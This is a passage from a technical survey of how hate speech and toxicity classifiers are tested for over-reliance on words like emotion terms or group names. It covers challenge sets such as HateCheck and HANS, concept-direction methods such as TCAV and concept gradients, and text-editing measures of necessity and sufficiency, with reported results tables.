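| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 | 100% | 0% |

The model in the fourth row flags every harmless post at a threshold of 0.5, so it behaves exactly like the model in the first row. Its ROC area shows that it can still distinguish harmless posts from the others, and raising the threshold to 0.9 would fix it, but no threshold would fix the model in the first row.

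Hartmann and colleagues reported several of these measures in their 2024 audit. On ToxiGen, a dataset of mostly implicit hate, Perspective missed 75% of the hateful texts and wrongly flagged only 1% of the others. Its accuracy was 62%, but its ROC area was 0.83, so a lower threshold would have helped a lot. On a dataset of explicit hate, Google's service flagged 77% of the harmless texts and had a ROC area of 0.52, so changing its threshold would have exchanged one kind of error for the other.

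### The grammar that comes with the new label

If every input contains the feature, something else has to change to make some inputs harmless. A model may fail because it handles that other change incorrectly, even if it doesn't rely too much on the feature.

Joshi and colleagues demonstrated this with word overlap. Their models decided whether one sentence follows from another after training on MNLI, the large collection of sentence pairs. HANS, a challenge set that Thomas McCoy and colleagues published in 2019, contains only pairs in which every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. In half of them the second sentence follows, and in the other half it doesn't. Joshi and colleagues compared the results on HANS with results on pairs from MNLI itself in which more than 80% of the words overlapped. The table gives the accuracy for each kind of pair:

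| Model | HANS, follows | HANS, doesn't follow | MNLI, follows | MNLI, doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 99.2% | 12.9% | 96.4% | 82.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 99.9% | 56.2% | 97.1% | 93.6% |

RoBERTa-large accepted 44% of the false inferences in HANS, which suggests a serious problem, but only 6% of those in the MNLI pairs. Joshi and colleagues attribute the difference to grammar that is common in HANS and rare in MNLI. For example, a model has to interpret the passive voice correctly to reject the inference from "The senators were helped by the managers" to "The senators helped the managers". Other pairs depend on words like "probably".

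The MNLI result shows that high overlap isn't sufficient for RoBERTa-large to accept an inference. But unfamiliar grammar can't fully explain its errors on HANS, because confusion alone would cause mistakes in both directions, and RoBERTa-large almost never rejected a valid inference. The model seems to accept high-overlap inferences by default, but can reject them when it detects a reason to. The MNLI pairs may also be too easy, if many of the invalid inferences contain an obvious clue such as "not".

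BERT still had this weakness in 2026, when Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT-base on MNLI in the usual way. The model classified 84.6% of ordinary MNLI pairs correctly, but it rejected only 9.5% of the false inferences in the part of HANS that tests word overlap most directly. The HANS score had a standard deviation of 9.8 points across training runs.

Larger models do better. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025), GPT-4o scored 91% on MNLI and 82% on HANS without being given any examples. Adding a diagram of each sentence's meaning raised its HANS score to 87% but lowered its MNLI score to 75%. Min and colleagues concluded that the diagrams exaggerated small differences in wording and made the model reject more inferences, including valid ones. A higher score on a challenge set therefore doesn't always mean that the model is using context better, and an ordinary test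 can help show when it isn't.

F21 could have the same problem as HANS. A classifier might handle "disgusting" well in most contexts but fail to account for how "You have to stop calling" changes the meaning of the words that follow. Testing several kinds of harmless context makes this explanation easier to check. In Röttger and colleagues' tests, Perspective correctly classified 18% of the denouncements in F21, 16% of denouncements that quoted hate directly and 4% of negated statements such as "No [group] deserves to die". These constructions have little in common except the hateful phrase, so trouble with a single construction probably doesn't explain all three results.

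### Results for current models

Small language models were still failing this test in 2025. Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, asked three of them to classify the HateCheck posts under many different definitions of hate speech. On average, they flagged these shares of the posts in F2 and F21:

| Model | Hateful descriptions (F2) | Denouncements (F21) |
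|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 99.8% | 80.5% |
| Flan-T5-XL | 92.9% | 68.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 77.9% | 42.1% |

Llama's figures are close to Perspective's from 2020. It wrongly flagged only 8% of neutral statements about a group and 4% of insults to objects, so it too seems to have reacted to the combination of a group and a hateful description. Definitions didn't help Llama, which misjudged 48% of the harmless posts that resemble hate (a category that includes the denouncements) without a definition and 67% with one that mentioned implicit hate.

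The best current models do far better on HateCheck as a whole. *To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026) reports macro-F1 scores of 0.976 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and 0.974 for its GPT-5.6 Luna. Macro-F1 combines precision and recall for each class, then averages the two classes. DistilBERT, a small classifier, scored 0.27 after training on one collection of social media comments and 0.33 after training on another. But it scored 0.85 after training on posts that people had written to fool classifiers, which suggests that the training examples matter as well as the size of the model.

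A model can score high overall and still fail one test. HateCheck has 1,165 harmless posts, and a macro-F1 of 0.976 is consistent with about 75 false alarms if the model misses no hateful posts. If all 75 were among the 141 denouncements in F21, Sol would be wrong about more than half of them. That is unlikely, but only separate results for F2 and F21 could rule it out.

*Same Sentence, Different Construct* shows more clearly where current models go wrong. In September 2026, the four language models it tested got between 95.3% and 96.6% right on HateCheck, weighting hateful and non-hateful posts equally. All four misjudged the same 26 posts, about ten times as many as expected if their errors were independent. In 24 of these, the target was an individual or a group that HateCheck doesn't count as protected, as in "You are human garbage". HateCheck labels such posts as not hateful, but many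 people would call them abusive. These errors come from a disagreement about what hate speech is, so they are little evidence of whether the models read the context.

One of the four, Hy4, also made the opposite mistake. It flagged "I really can't stand trans people like you" but not the same sentence about women, which it described as personal dislike of one individual. Across identical templates, it missed hateful posts about women 8.3 percentage points more often than those about the other groups. Mistakes like this lower a model's accuracy on a challenge set and raise its False_Suff, even though the model is reacting too little to the hateful words.

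Good results in English may not carry over to other languages. *SEAHateCheck* (2026) applies HateCheck's method to Southeast Asian languages. In one set of its results, Gemini caught 98% of the hateful posts that described a group in very negative terms, o3 caught 87%, and DeepSeek caught 51%.

Even a perfect score would prove little because, as Röttger and colleagues point out, passing a test shows only that a model lacks one weakness. HateCheck has also been public for years, and Paschalides and colleagues could not rule out that the models had seen it in training.

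Real posts are harder to classify than HateCheck's short, clear sentences. On HateXplain, a dataset of social media posts, Paschalides and colleagues found that Luna caught 94% of the hateful posts, but only 49% of the posts it flagged were hateful. Some of these errors came from mistaking merely offensive posts for hateful ones, and even Sol labelled 42% of the offensive posts as hate. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 could catch most of the hate in a large sample of tweets only if it also flagged a great many harmless ones.

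A balanced challenge set can't show what share of a model's flags will be false alarms in use, because hate is rare on most platforms. Suppose a model flags 95% of hateful posts and 5% of harmless ones, so it scores 95% on a balanced set. On a platform where 100 of every 10,000 posts are hateful, it will flag 95 hateful posts and 495 harmless ones, so about five of every six flags will be false alarms.

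## Testing with concept directions inside the network

Someone has to write or collect a new challenge set of labelled posts for each new concept. Nejadgholi and colleagues wanted a test that needs only a list of emotion words and access to the classifier's internal calculations. They adapted TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), a method that *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced to explain image classifiers.

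### From examples to a direction

A neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer turns the numbers from the previous layer into a new list of numbers, its activations. If we treat these numbers as coordinates, every input becomes a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions or more, and TCAV looks for a direction in that space that corresponds to a concept. In Kim and colleagues' main example, the network recognises zebras and the concept is "striped". The method has five steps:

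1. Collect examples of the concept, such as photographs of striped objects, and a set of random photographs.
2. Run both sets through the network and record their activations at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets, which means finding a flat boundary between them.
4. Take the vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to the boundary and points towards the concept examples. This is the concept activation vector, or CAV.
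5. For each zebra photograph, calculate whether a tiny step along the CAV would raise the network's score for "zebra".

The quantity in the last step is a directional derivative, the slope of the score in the direction of the concept:

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v.

Here f(x) is the list of activations for input x, v is the CAV, and h is the rest of the network, which turns the activations into a logit. A logit is the raw score before the network converts it to a number between 0 and 1, and a logit of 0 becomes 0.5. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S(x) is positive.

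Even a random set of examples produces a direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with fresh random photographs, and use a t-test to check that the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. In one layer, "dotted" got a high score for zebras but failed this test.

Kim and colleagues checked TCAV on networks trained with photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, with captions that were sometimes wrong. They tested each network on photographs without captions to find out whether it relied on the picture or the caption, and the TCAV scores closely matched the results. They also applied TCAV to a model that grades diabetic eye disease. For the mild grade, TCAV gave a relatively high score to a kind of aneurysm that doctors associate with a more severe grade, and the model did often grade mild cases as moderate.

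### How often the score rises, and by how much

In 2023, Nejadgholi and colleagues applied TCAV to the Jigsaw, Civil Comments and TweetEval classifiers. Their concept examples were sentences of the form "[group] are [emotion word]", with seven protected groups and nearly 400 words for disgust and anger. They trained each CAV to separate 50 of these sentences from 200 random tweets, then measured the slopes on 2,000 tweets. They renamed the usual TCAV score TCAV_dir and added a second measure, TCAV_mag:

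TCAV_dir = (number of inputs with S(x) > 0) / (number of inputs),

TCAV_mag = (sum of S(x) over inputs with S(x) > 0) / (number of inputs).

TCAV_dir measures how often a small step towards the concept raises the score. TCAV_mag measures how steeply the score rises, counting a negative slope as zero. For comparison, Nejadgholi and colleagues computed both measures for "random concepts", whose examples were also random tweets:

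| Classifier | TCAV_dir | TCAV_dir, random | TCAV_mag | TCAV_mag, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TweetEval | 1.00 | 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Jigsaw | 1.00 | 0.7 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Civil Comments | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

Both measures differed significantly from the random figures for TweetEval, but only TCAV_dir did for Jigsaw and only TCAV_mag did for Civil Comments. Nejadgholi and colleagues take a high TCAV_dir to mean that the classifier associates the concept with abuse, and a high TCAV_mag to mean that the association may be strong enough to override the context. By this reading, TweetEval has the worst false sufficiency, which matches the HateCheck challenge set, where it also had the highest False_Suff.

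Random concepts often get a TCAV_dir close to 1.00, so a single score of 1.00 is weak evidence that a concept matters to the model. For TweetEval and Jigsaw, the scores of random concepts averaged 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.4. The largest standard deviation possible with that average is √(0.7 × 0.3) = 0.46, which occurs when every score is exactly 0 or 1. Most random concepts must therefore have scored close to 0 or 1, which means that a meaningless direction often raised the score of nearly every tweet. Unlike the random concepts, the real concept scored 1.00 in run after run.

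Nejadgholi and colleagues repeated the test for four separate emotions, using sentences such as "They are disgusting" with no protected group. TCAV_mag came out as follows:

| Emotion | TweetEval | Jigsaw | Civil Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Anger | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Fear | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Sadness | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

They consider these results consistent with those from their second challenge set, and TweetEval is worst on both measures. But TCAV_mag is higher for Jigsaw than for Civil Comments on all four emotions, while False_Suff is lower for Jigsaw on all four. For anger, Civil Comments has about an eighth of TweetEval's TCAV_mag but almost the same False_Suff (0.35 and 0.36). The flaws of the challenge set and of False_Suff described earlier may partly explain these differences. The two measures agree only on which classifier is worst,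 and two unrelated rankings of three classifiers would agree on that a third of the time.

TweetEval also differs from the other two in its training data. It was trained on tweets, while they were trained on comments on news sites and Wikipedia talk pages. Nejadgholi and colleagues measured all the slopes on tweets, so some of the difference in TCAV_mag could come from the training data.

### Why a steep slope doesn't show sufficiency

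A slope describes the effect of a tiny step, but an emotion word is not a tiny step. Three imaginary classifiers show how misleading the slope can be. Let c be 1 if a post contains an emotion word and 0 if it doesn't, and let x be 1 if the rest of the text would make such a word abusive and 0 if it wouldn't. Each classifier flags a post when its logit is above 0, and the CAV points exactly along c. The table gives the slopes for posts without an emotion word:

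| Logit | TCAV_dir | TCAV_mag | Logit for a harmless post with the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4c + 4x − 6 | 1 | 4 | −2 (not flagged) |
| 2c − 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 (flagged) |
| 10c² − 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 (flagged) |

The classifier with the steepest slope is the only one that uses the context. The other two flag every post with an emotion word, and the third has a slope of zero because its curve is flat at c = 0 and rises later, so TCAV_mag ranks the three in the wrong order. A concept is sufficient if it pushes the logit above the threshold in every context. That depends on how far below the threshold the logit starts, how far the word moves it and how much the context can pull it back.

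TCAV_mag also depends on the scale of the activations. Suppose a developer multiplies all the activations in a layer by 10 and divides the weights that use them by 10. Every post gets the same score as before, but TCAV_mag falls to a tenth of its value. Comparing TCAV_mag across classifiers therefore makes sense only if their activations have similar scales. We could correct for this by multiplying each slope by the average distance, along the CAV, between posts with the concept and posts without it. The product would not depend on the scale and would estimate how much the whole word changes the logit, although it would still assume a constant slope.

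Another way to correct for scale is to divide each classifier's figure for emotion words by its figure for random concepts. For Jigsaw, the result is about 1, so emotion words have no more influence than an arbitrary direction. But the random figures for TweetEval and Civil Comments, 0.01 and 0.00, are too small after rounding to show which has the higher ratio, so TweetEval's lead depends on comparing raw magnitudes.

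Nejadgholi and colleagues also measured the slope late in the network, after RoBERTa has processed the whole post and only the final scoring step remains. A classifier can use context before that point, so it might place "You have to stop calling them disgusting" far from "They are disgusting" and give the first a low score. The slope towards the concept could still be steep, because the final step should raise the score of posts that do resemble "They are disgusting".

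The choice of concept examples makes this worse. Sentences such as "[group] are disgusting" are abusive, while most random tweets presumably are not, so a boundary between the two sets also roughly separates abuse from ordinary speech. Even a perfect abuse classifier should have a steep slope in that direction. The second experiment reduces this problem by dropping the protected groups, but "They are disgusting" still sounds like an insult. It would be better to include abusive posts without emotion words in the comparison set and harmless posts with emotion words in the concept set, but collecting these posts would bring back much of the work of building a challenge set.

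Nejadgholi and colleagues advise using their scores only for comparisons, and only for concepts already known to be important and over-represented in the training data. These limits are sensible, but they don't solve the problem of scale, which affects comparisons most of all. TCAV_mag can help choose which classifier to examine first, but it can't show that the classifier treats the concept as sufficient.

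### Concepts that a flat boundary can't separate

TCAV also assumes that a flat boundary can separate the concept from everything else. Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Gradient*, drop this assumption. They replace the linear classifier with any differentiable function g that measures how strongly an input shows the concept. If f is now the model's output, the concept gradient is

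CG(x) = ∇g(x) · ∇f(x) / ‖∇g(x)‖².

A small step ε∇g/‖∇g‖² in the direction that increases the concept fastest raises g by ε and changes f by ε × CG. The concept gradient (CG) is therefore the change in the output per unit of concept. When g is linear with a weight vector of length 1, the concept gradient reduces to the slope used in TCAV.

*Concept-Based Interpretability for Toxicity Detection* (Garg, Singh and colleagues, 2025) applied concept gradients to a RoBERTa classifier trained on comments from news sites. The concepts were five kinds of toxic language: obscenity, threats, insults, sexually explicit language and identity attacks. A nonlinear model detected them with an average accuracy of 90%, compared with 82% for a linear one, which suggests that a linear boundary misses part of what the concepts have in common.

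The classifier wrongly flagged 71 of 5,000 harmless test comments. For these comments, the CAV scores suggested that more obscenity or sexual language would make the model more likely to call them harmless. The concept gradients suggested that more of any of the five concepts would make the model less likely to do so, which is more plausible. But 71 comments is a small sample, and Garg and colleagues had no independent measure of what the model relied on.

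Their results also illustrate the weakness of slopes. Concept gradients for these wrongly flagged comments were only 15% to 32% as large as for harmless comments that the model classified correctly. We might expect large gradients if the model made these errors because it relied too heavily on toxic concepts, but the concepts may already have raised the score so far that adding more had little effect. Or positive and negative values may have cancelled out, since Garg and colleagues define their average with absolute values but publish signed averages.

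Garg and colleagues then tested whether the model's reliance on toxic words would persist after a change in the training data. They trained one version on 4,000 comments and another with 1,000 generated toxic sentences added, none of which contained the suspected words. They tested both on 200 comments from another source. With the added sentences, false alarms rose from 9 to 15 out of 104 harmless comments, and missed toxic comments stayed at 9. This is not surprising, because toxic sentences without the words teach the model that the words are not necessary. The model needs harmless sentences that contain the words to learn that they are not sufficient. Garg and colleagues ruled these out because they thought explicit toxic words inherently contribute to toxicity, but their test data included the harmless comment "Damn it feels great to see a good Bulls team".

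### How stable the direction is

A CAV varies with the random examples used to compute it. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) proved that, under mild conditions, this variance shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. They confirmed the result on images, tables, text, and combinations of images and text.

The TCAV score often doesn't improve in the same way. It counts only whether each slope is positive, so a tiny change in the CAV can flip the sign of a slope close to zero. If many inputs have slopes close to zero, the score keeps varying however many examples each run uses. One run might give 0.7 and the next 0.5, which would lead to different conclusions about the concept. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend splitting the random examples among several runs and averaging the scores, because the variance of the average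 falls in proportion to the number of runs. On Civil Comments, TCAV_dir for disgust averaged 0.48 with a standard deviation of 0.37, so a conclusion based on a single run would have been unreliable.

Averaging removes random variation but not a bias that every run shares. *Concept activation vectors* (Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025) shows that a CAV can depend strongly on the kind of examples chosen to represent the absence of the concept, a choice that is often arbitrary. A classifier that separates "They are disgusting" from random tweets can use the sentence's length, grammar or lack of hashtags as well as the emotion word. Comparing "They are disgusting" with "They are early" would give a direction closer to emotion alone.

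The direction can also represent something quite different from its name. Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili examined concept detectors that other researchers had trained on a network for recognising scenes. The detectors for sheep, cows and elephants responded most strongly to pictures of bare dirt, such as a horse-racing track. The layer apparently no longer distinguished the animals, a distinction the network didn't need for its task.

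A more serious bias arises when the concept correlates with the class or with other concepts in the data used for the test. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained a network to recognise skin cancer from photographs without an artificial microscope lens, so the network could not have learned to rely on that artefact. They then tested it on photographs in which the lens appeared mostly with melanoma, raising the correlation in steps from 0.30 to 0.94. The lens's scores from two kinds of CAV were high at every correlation level. Its score from a linear probe, a simple classifier that measures how easily a concept can be read from the activations, rose with the correlation until the lens accounted for 12% of the total importance of all the concepts.

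Rane and colleagues propose a method that divides the variation in a layer among all the concepts and the outcome at once, instead of testing each concept alone. The method attributed less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers to the lens. In networks that had learned to use the lens, its share of the final logit rose with the strength of the shortcut, up to 43%. This makes the method better than a CAV for detecting whether a network uses a concept at all. But it doesn't measure sufficiency, because a concept that accounts for much of the variation in a layer may not produce a prediction without other concepts.

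### Plotting the concept against the class

Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili avoid both the flat boundary and the slope. They split the network at some layer and copy everything after it. They then retrain the copy, starting from the original weights, to detect the concept instead of the class. If the copy can't learn to do this, they conclude that the original, which has the same structure, could not have used the concept from that layer onwards.

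They then run a sample of unlabelled inputs through both versions and plot the probability of the concept on the horizontal axis and the probability of the class on the vertical axis. An empty corner means the same as an empty cell in a two-by-two table. For example, if the top left corner is empty, the concept is necessary for the prediction.

To turn the plot into a number, they count exceptions at every threshold t. Let C be the probability of the concept and T the probability of the class. An input is an exception to necessity if T is above t and C is below 1 − t. The score combines two proportions:

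P = P(C > 1 − t | T > t),

R = P(T < t | C < 1 − t),

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

P is the share of inputs in the class that have the concept, and R is the share of inputs without the concept that are not in the class. P corresponds to the rule that inputs in the class have the concept, and R corresponds to its contrapositive. F1 is the harmonic mean of P and R. The necessity score is the area under the F1 curve as t goes from 0 to 1. Swapping C and T gives the sufficiency score.

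Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili treat an area of 0.5 as a sign of no relationship. They prove this for the case where C and T are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Then P = R = t, so F1 = t and the area is 0.5. But a well-trained network's probabilities often cluster near 0 and 1. Suppose that 90% of inputs clearly have the concept, 10% clearly belong to the class, and the two are independent. P and R are then both 0.9 at every threshold, so the area is also 0.9. The concept appears highly necessary only because it is common and the class is rare.

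Experiments in 2021 tested the method on AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, using the dog and cat photographs with matching captions. The caption "dog" had a necessity score of 0.98 for the prediction "dog". In a network trained with random words as captions, the experiments found no real relationship between caption and prediction. Another network was trained on handwritten digits, each printed in one of two colours reserved for that digit. The colours of the digit 1 had a necessity score of 0.86 for the prediction "1". They had a negative necessity score of 0.93 for the prediction "0", which means that this prediction requires their absence.

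One experiment compared their method with slopes like those in TCAV. They measured the influence of the caption "cat" on the prediction "dog", which never occurred together in training. The slopes were positive for every image in the sample, which wrongly suggests that a cat caption makes the network more likely to predict "dog". Replacing the linear concept classifier with a nonlinear one gave similar results, so the linear boundary was not the only problem. Their method gave the right answer, with a score of 0.96 for negative necessity.

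### Whether the score is causal

Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili say they aim to find the causal relationships that a network has learned, but their score is a graded measure of containment. If every dog photograph in the sample has the caption "dog", a network that uses only the animal and one that uses only the caption will predict "dog" for exactly the same photographs. As long as the layer still contains information about the caption, both can get a necessity score close to 1, so we can't tell from a score of 0.98 which kind of network we have.

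The comparison with TCAV provides better evidence, because that sample contained dogs and cats with either caption. A network that ignored captions would have predicted "dog" for about half of the images with a cat caption. The score was 0.96, so this almost never happened, and the caption seems to have controlled the prediction. The method gave a causal answer here because the researchers had removed the correlation between captions and animals. However, the plot uses the retrained copy's estimate of the caption, and that copy might also respond to cats because it started from a network trained on cat photographs. Plotting the true captions, which the researchers knew, would remove this doubt.

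Their general advice would remove this advantage. They recommend a sample that resembles the inputs the network is likely to receive, and warn against filling it with unusual cases such as doctors who wear stethoscopes while repairing cars. That sample is right for measuring how often a rule holds in practice, but the unusual cases are the informative ones for finding out what the network uses.

An abuse classifier would have the same problem. If all probabilities are 0 or 1, an emotion word's sufficiency scores for the lookup, lottery and contextual classifiers equal the proportions calculated earlier, so they don't show that the lottery classifier ignores context either.

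### Changing the concept and nothing else

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define a measure that is causal from the start. The causal concept effect is the average change in a classifier's output when someone adds the concept to an input and leaves everything else as it was:

CaCE = E[f | do(C = 1)] − E[f | do(C = 0)].

do(C = 1) means that we set the concept to present, as in Pearl's interventions. Without the interventions, the formula becomes E[f | C = 1] − E[f | C = 0], which compares inputs that happen to have the concept with inputs that don't.

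Goyal and colleagues trained networks to distinguish horizontal bars from vertical ones. The bars were red or green, and the researchers controlled how strongly colour correlated with orientation in the data. Because they drew the bars themselves, they could change a bar's colour and nothing else:

| Red among horizontal bars | Red among vertical bars | Causal concept effect | Difference without intervention | TCAV score |
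|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the first row, colour had no effect on the network, yet it got a TCAV score of 0.76. In another case, 90% of horizontal bars and 10% of vertical bars were red. With enough training data, the network learned to ignore colour, but the TCAV score was still 1.0, probably because colour and orientation were correlated. If the concept examples came from the same data, 90% of the green bars were vertical, so the direction for "green" could partly have been a direction for "vertical". TCAV's t-test can't prevent this, because it only rules out directions that are no better than random.

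Another possible reason is that the TCAV score counts a tiny positive slope the same as a steep one. TCAV_mag would help with that, which is a good reason to measure magnitude, even though a large magnitude doesn't establish sufficiency.

The causal concept effect doesn't establish sufficiency either, because it is a difference between two rates. Suppose one model flags 100% of posts with an emotion word added and 40% with emotion words removed, while another flags 60% and 0%. Both models have an effect of 0.6, but only the first treats the word as sufficient. The first term of the formula, E[f | do(C = 1)], is a better measure of sufficiency because it gives the share of posts the model would flag if all posts contained the word. It still needs to be compared with the labels, because adding an emotion word makes some harmless posts abusive.

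No one can switch a concept on or off in a real photograph, so Goyal and colleagues trained a generative model to produce pairs of images that differ only in the concept. For the bars, one version of this approach gave estimated effects of 0.02 and 0.59, where the true values were 0.00 and 0.58. But a generative model learns from the same kind of data as the classifier, so it may also learn the correlations, and might add a car along with a bicycle. Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili object that sufficiently accurate generative models may not be available in practice.

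Developers can instead build the concepts into the classifier. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) describes a toxicity classifier based on the language model ModernBERT, with internal dimensions that represent named concepts and that people can inspect and change. An ordinary version was more accurate, but the difference was moderate on the main toxicity label. With such a model, an analyst could raise a concept's dimension to its maximum for a set of harmless posts and count how many the model then flags. Unlike TCAV's tiny step, this change would be large enough to test sufficiency, provided that the dimension represents the concept and not something that usually accompanies it.

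## Testing by editing the text

Few classifiers have named internal dimensions that an analyst can adjust, but anyone who can run a classifier can edit its input. What an edit reveals depends on which part changes, as three edits of a flagged post, "Those people are disgusting", show:

| Edited post | What changes | Correct label | What it means if the flag stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Those people turn my stomach" | The wording | Abusive | The model doesn't need the word "disgusting" |
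| "Those people are early" | The concept | Harmless | The model doesn't need negative emotion |
| "Those sandwiches are disgusting" | The context | Harmless | The emotion word may be enough for the model |

A single edit covers a single post, so researchers make many edits and count the results.

### Masking words and filling the gaps

Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, gave each word of a flagged post a score for necessity and another for sufficiency. Their main example is "I hate women". A hate speech classifier should need the word "women" to flag this sentence, because "I hate oranges" is not hate speech. But it shouldn't treat the word as enough, because most sentences about women are harmless. The scores for "women" come from four steps:

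1. Mask a random selection of words. For necessity, the selection always includes "women", and for sufficiency, it never does.
2. Have a language model fill each gap with a short phrase.
3. Run the classifier on the new sentences, about 100 for each word and each measure.
4. For necessity, count how often the prediction changes. For sufficiency, count how often the classifier still flags the sentence.

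The necessity test produced sentences such as "I hate surprises" and "I hate crying". In the sufficiency test, the original might become "I work with women".

For the language model, Balkır and colleagues used a version of GPT-2 that they had trained further on 130,430 posts labelled neutral. A model trained on all kinds of posts might fill the gap before "women" with something hateful. Even a good classifier would then flag the sentence, and "women" would seem sufficient for the flag when the other words had caused it.

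Neutral training can make a necessity test overstate how necessary a group name is. One original contained the claim that a group "are the dumbest people", and the language model changed it to "I don't believe that American people are the dumbest people". If a classifier doesn't flag the new version, the reason could be the missing group name or the added "I don't believe", but the method attributes the whole change in the classifier's output to the group name.

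### Adding the word or keeping it

The sufficiency that Balkır and colleagues define is not quite the one they measure. Their definition adapts Pearl's PS to the posts near the one in question:

S = P(flag after adding the word | no word and no flag before).

The procedure never adds the word. It keeps the word and changes the rest.

We can test whether a word is sufficient by inserting it into other posts or by keeping it and replacing the text around it, and the two tests can give opposite answers. The definition uses the first test, starting from the posts nearest to the original. For "I hate women", these include "I hate oranges" and "I hate Mondays". Replacing the last word with "women" makes both hateful, so a perfect classifier would flag both, and the word would be fully sufficient. If we instead keep "women" and replace "I hate" with neutral text, a perfect classifier flags almost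 nothing, and the word's sufficiency is close to 0. The two tests would agree if the definition started from ordinary neutral posts instead of near neighbours.

The procedure is better than the definition for finding a false rule, because we want to know whether "women" triggers a flag in a harmless context, and "I hate" is not a harmless context. The procedure also fits Balkır and colleagues' own view that a perfect model should give "women" a low sufficiency.

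Some tests cut a text down to a few selected words and measure how much the model's confidence changes. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) found that this change captures the influence of the discarded context. A large change may therefore come from losing that context, even if the selected words also influence the model.

### From one sentence to a classifier's errors

Balkır and colleagues trained six BERT classifiers on three datasets: Founta, Davidson and a collection of Reddit posts. For each dataset, one classifier learned to detect hate speech and the other learned to detect abuse of any kind. The researchers scored the words "women" and "Muslims" in explicitly hateful posts from HateCheck, the test collection by Röttger and colleagues. They then checked how often each classifier flagged neutral or positive statements about the same groups, such as "I love [group]". There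 were about 45 of these statements for each group:

| Classifier | "Women": sufficiency | Harmless posts flagged | "Muslims": sufficiency | Harmless posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | 0.29 | 2% | 0.81 | 78% |
| Founta, abuse | 0.34 | 2% | 0.82 | 78% |
| Davidson, hate | 0.21 | 2% | 0.74 | 78% |
| Davidson, abuse | 0.43 | 31% | 0.41 | 22% |
| Reddit, hate | 0.71 | 36% | 0.88 | 82% |
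| Reddit, abuse | 0.64 | 42% | 0.88 | 96% |

The scores came from hateful posts, but they predicted errors on harmless ones very well, with a correlation of 0.95 across the 12 pairs of figures. The pairs cover only two words and six closely related classifiers, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds. The result is still plausible, because a sentence that keeps "Muslims" and replaces the rest with neutral text is much like a neutral statement about Muslims. A score that starts from one hateful post therefore mostly measures how the classifier treats harmless posts containing the word, which is where false sufficiency shows up. Computing the score doesn't require a labelled collection of those harmless posts.

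The sufficiency scores don't match the flag rates, though. The Founta hate classifier gave "women" a sufficiency of 0.29 but flagged only 2% of the harmless statements. Part of the gap comes from averaging over edited sentences, many of which keep other words from the hateful original. The method gives these sentences less weight but doesn't exclude them. A sentence of n words with k changed has a weight of 1/(n − k).

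Suppose a classifier flags exactly those sentences that contain both "hate" and "women". There are three ways to edit "I hate women" while keeping "women": replace "I", replace "hate" or replace both. Their weights are 1/2, 1/2 and 1, and the classifier still flags only the first. If all three are equally common, the sufficiency of "women" is

(1/2) / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1) = 0.25,

although "women" is never enough by itself.

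Necessity has the same problem. In "These women disgust me so much", the word "so" had a necessity of 0.50 for the Founta hate classifier, presumably because many of the edits that removed "so" also removed "women" or "disgust". The scores are therefore safer for comparing words and classifiers than for estimating how often a rule holds.

That sentence also shows how one word can change the role of another. With "women", the word "disgust" had a necessity of 0.96, so the classifier rarely flagged the sentence without it. With "Muslims" instead, the group name scored 1 on both measures and "disgust" scored no more than 0.33 on either, so the group name was enough to get the sentence flagged and the emotion word hardly mattered.

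### What low necessity predicts

A hate speech classifier that doesn't need a group name should make a different mistake, which is to flag insults aimed at anything. Balkır and colleagues tested this on HateCheck's posts about objects ("I really can't stand cauliflower"), individuals ("You make me sick") and groups without protected status, such as artists:

| Classifier | Necessity of "women" | Necessity of "Muslims" | Objects | Individuals | Other groups |
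|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | 0.82 | 0.89 | 5% | 15% | 19% |
| Founta, abuse | 0.54 | 0.65 | 37% | 72% | 45% |
| Davidson, hate | 0.58 | 0.91 | 2% | 18% | 37% |
| Davidson, abuse | 0.82 | 0.83 | 14% | 28% | 26% |
| Reddit, hate | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Reddit, abuse | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0% | 61% | 40% |

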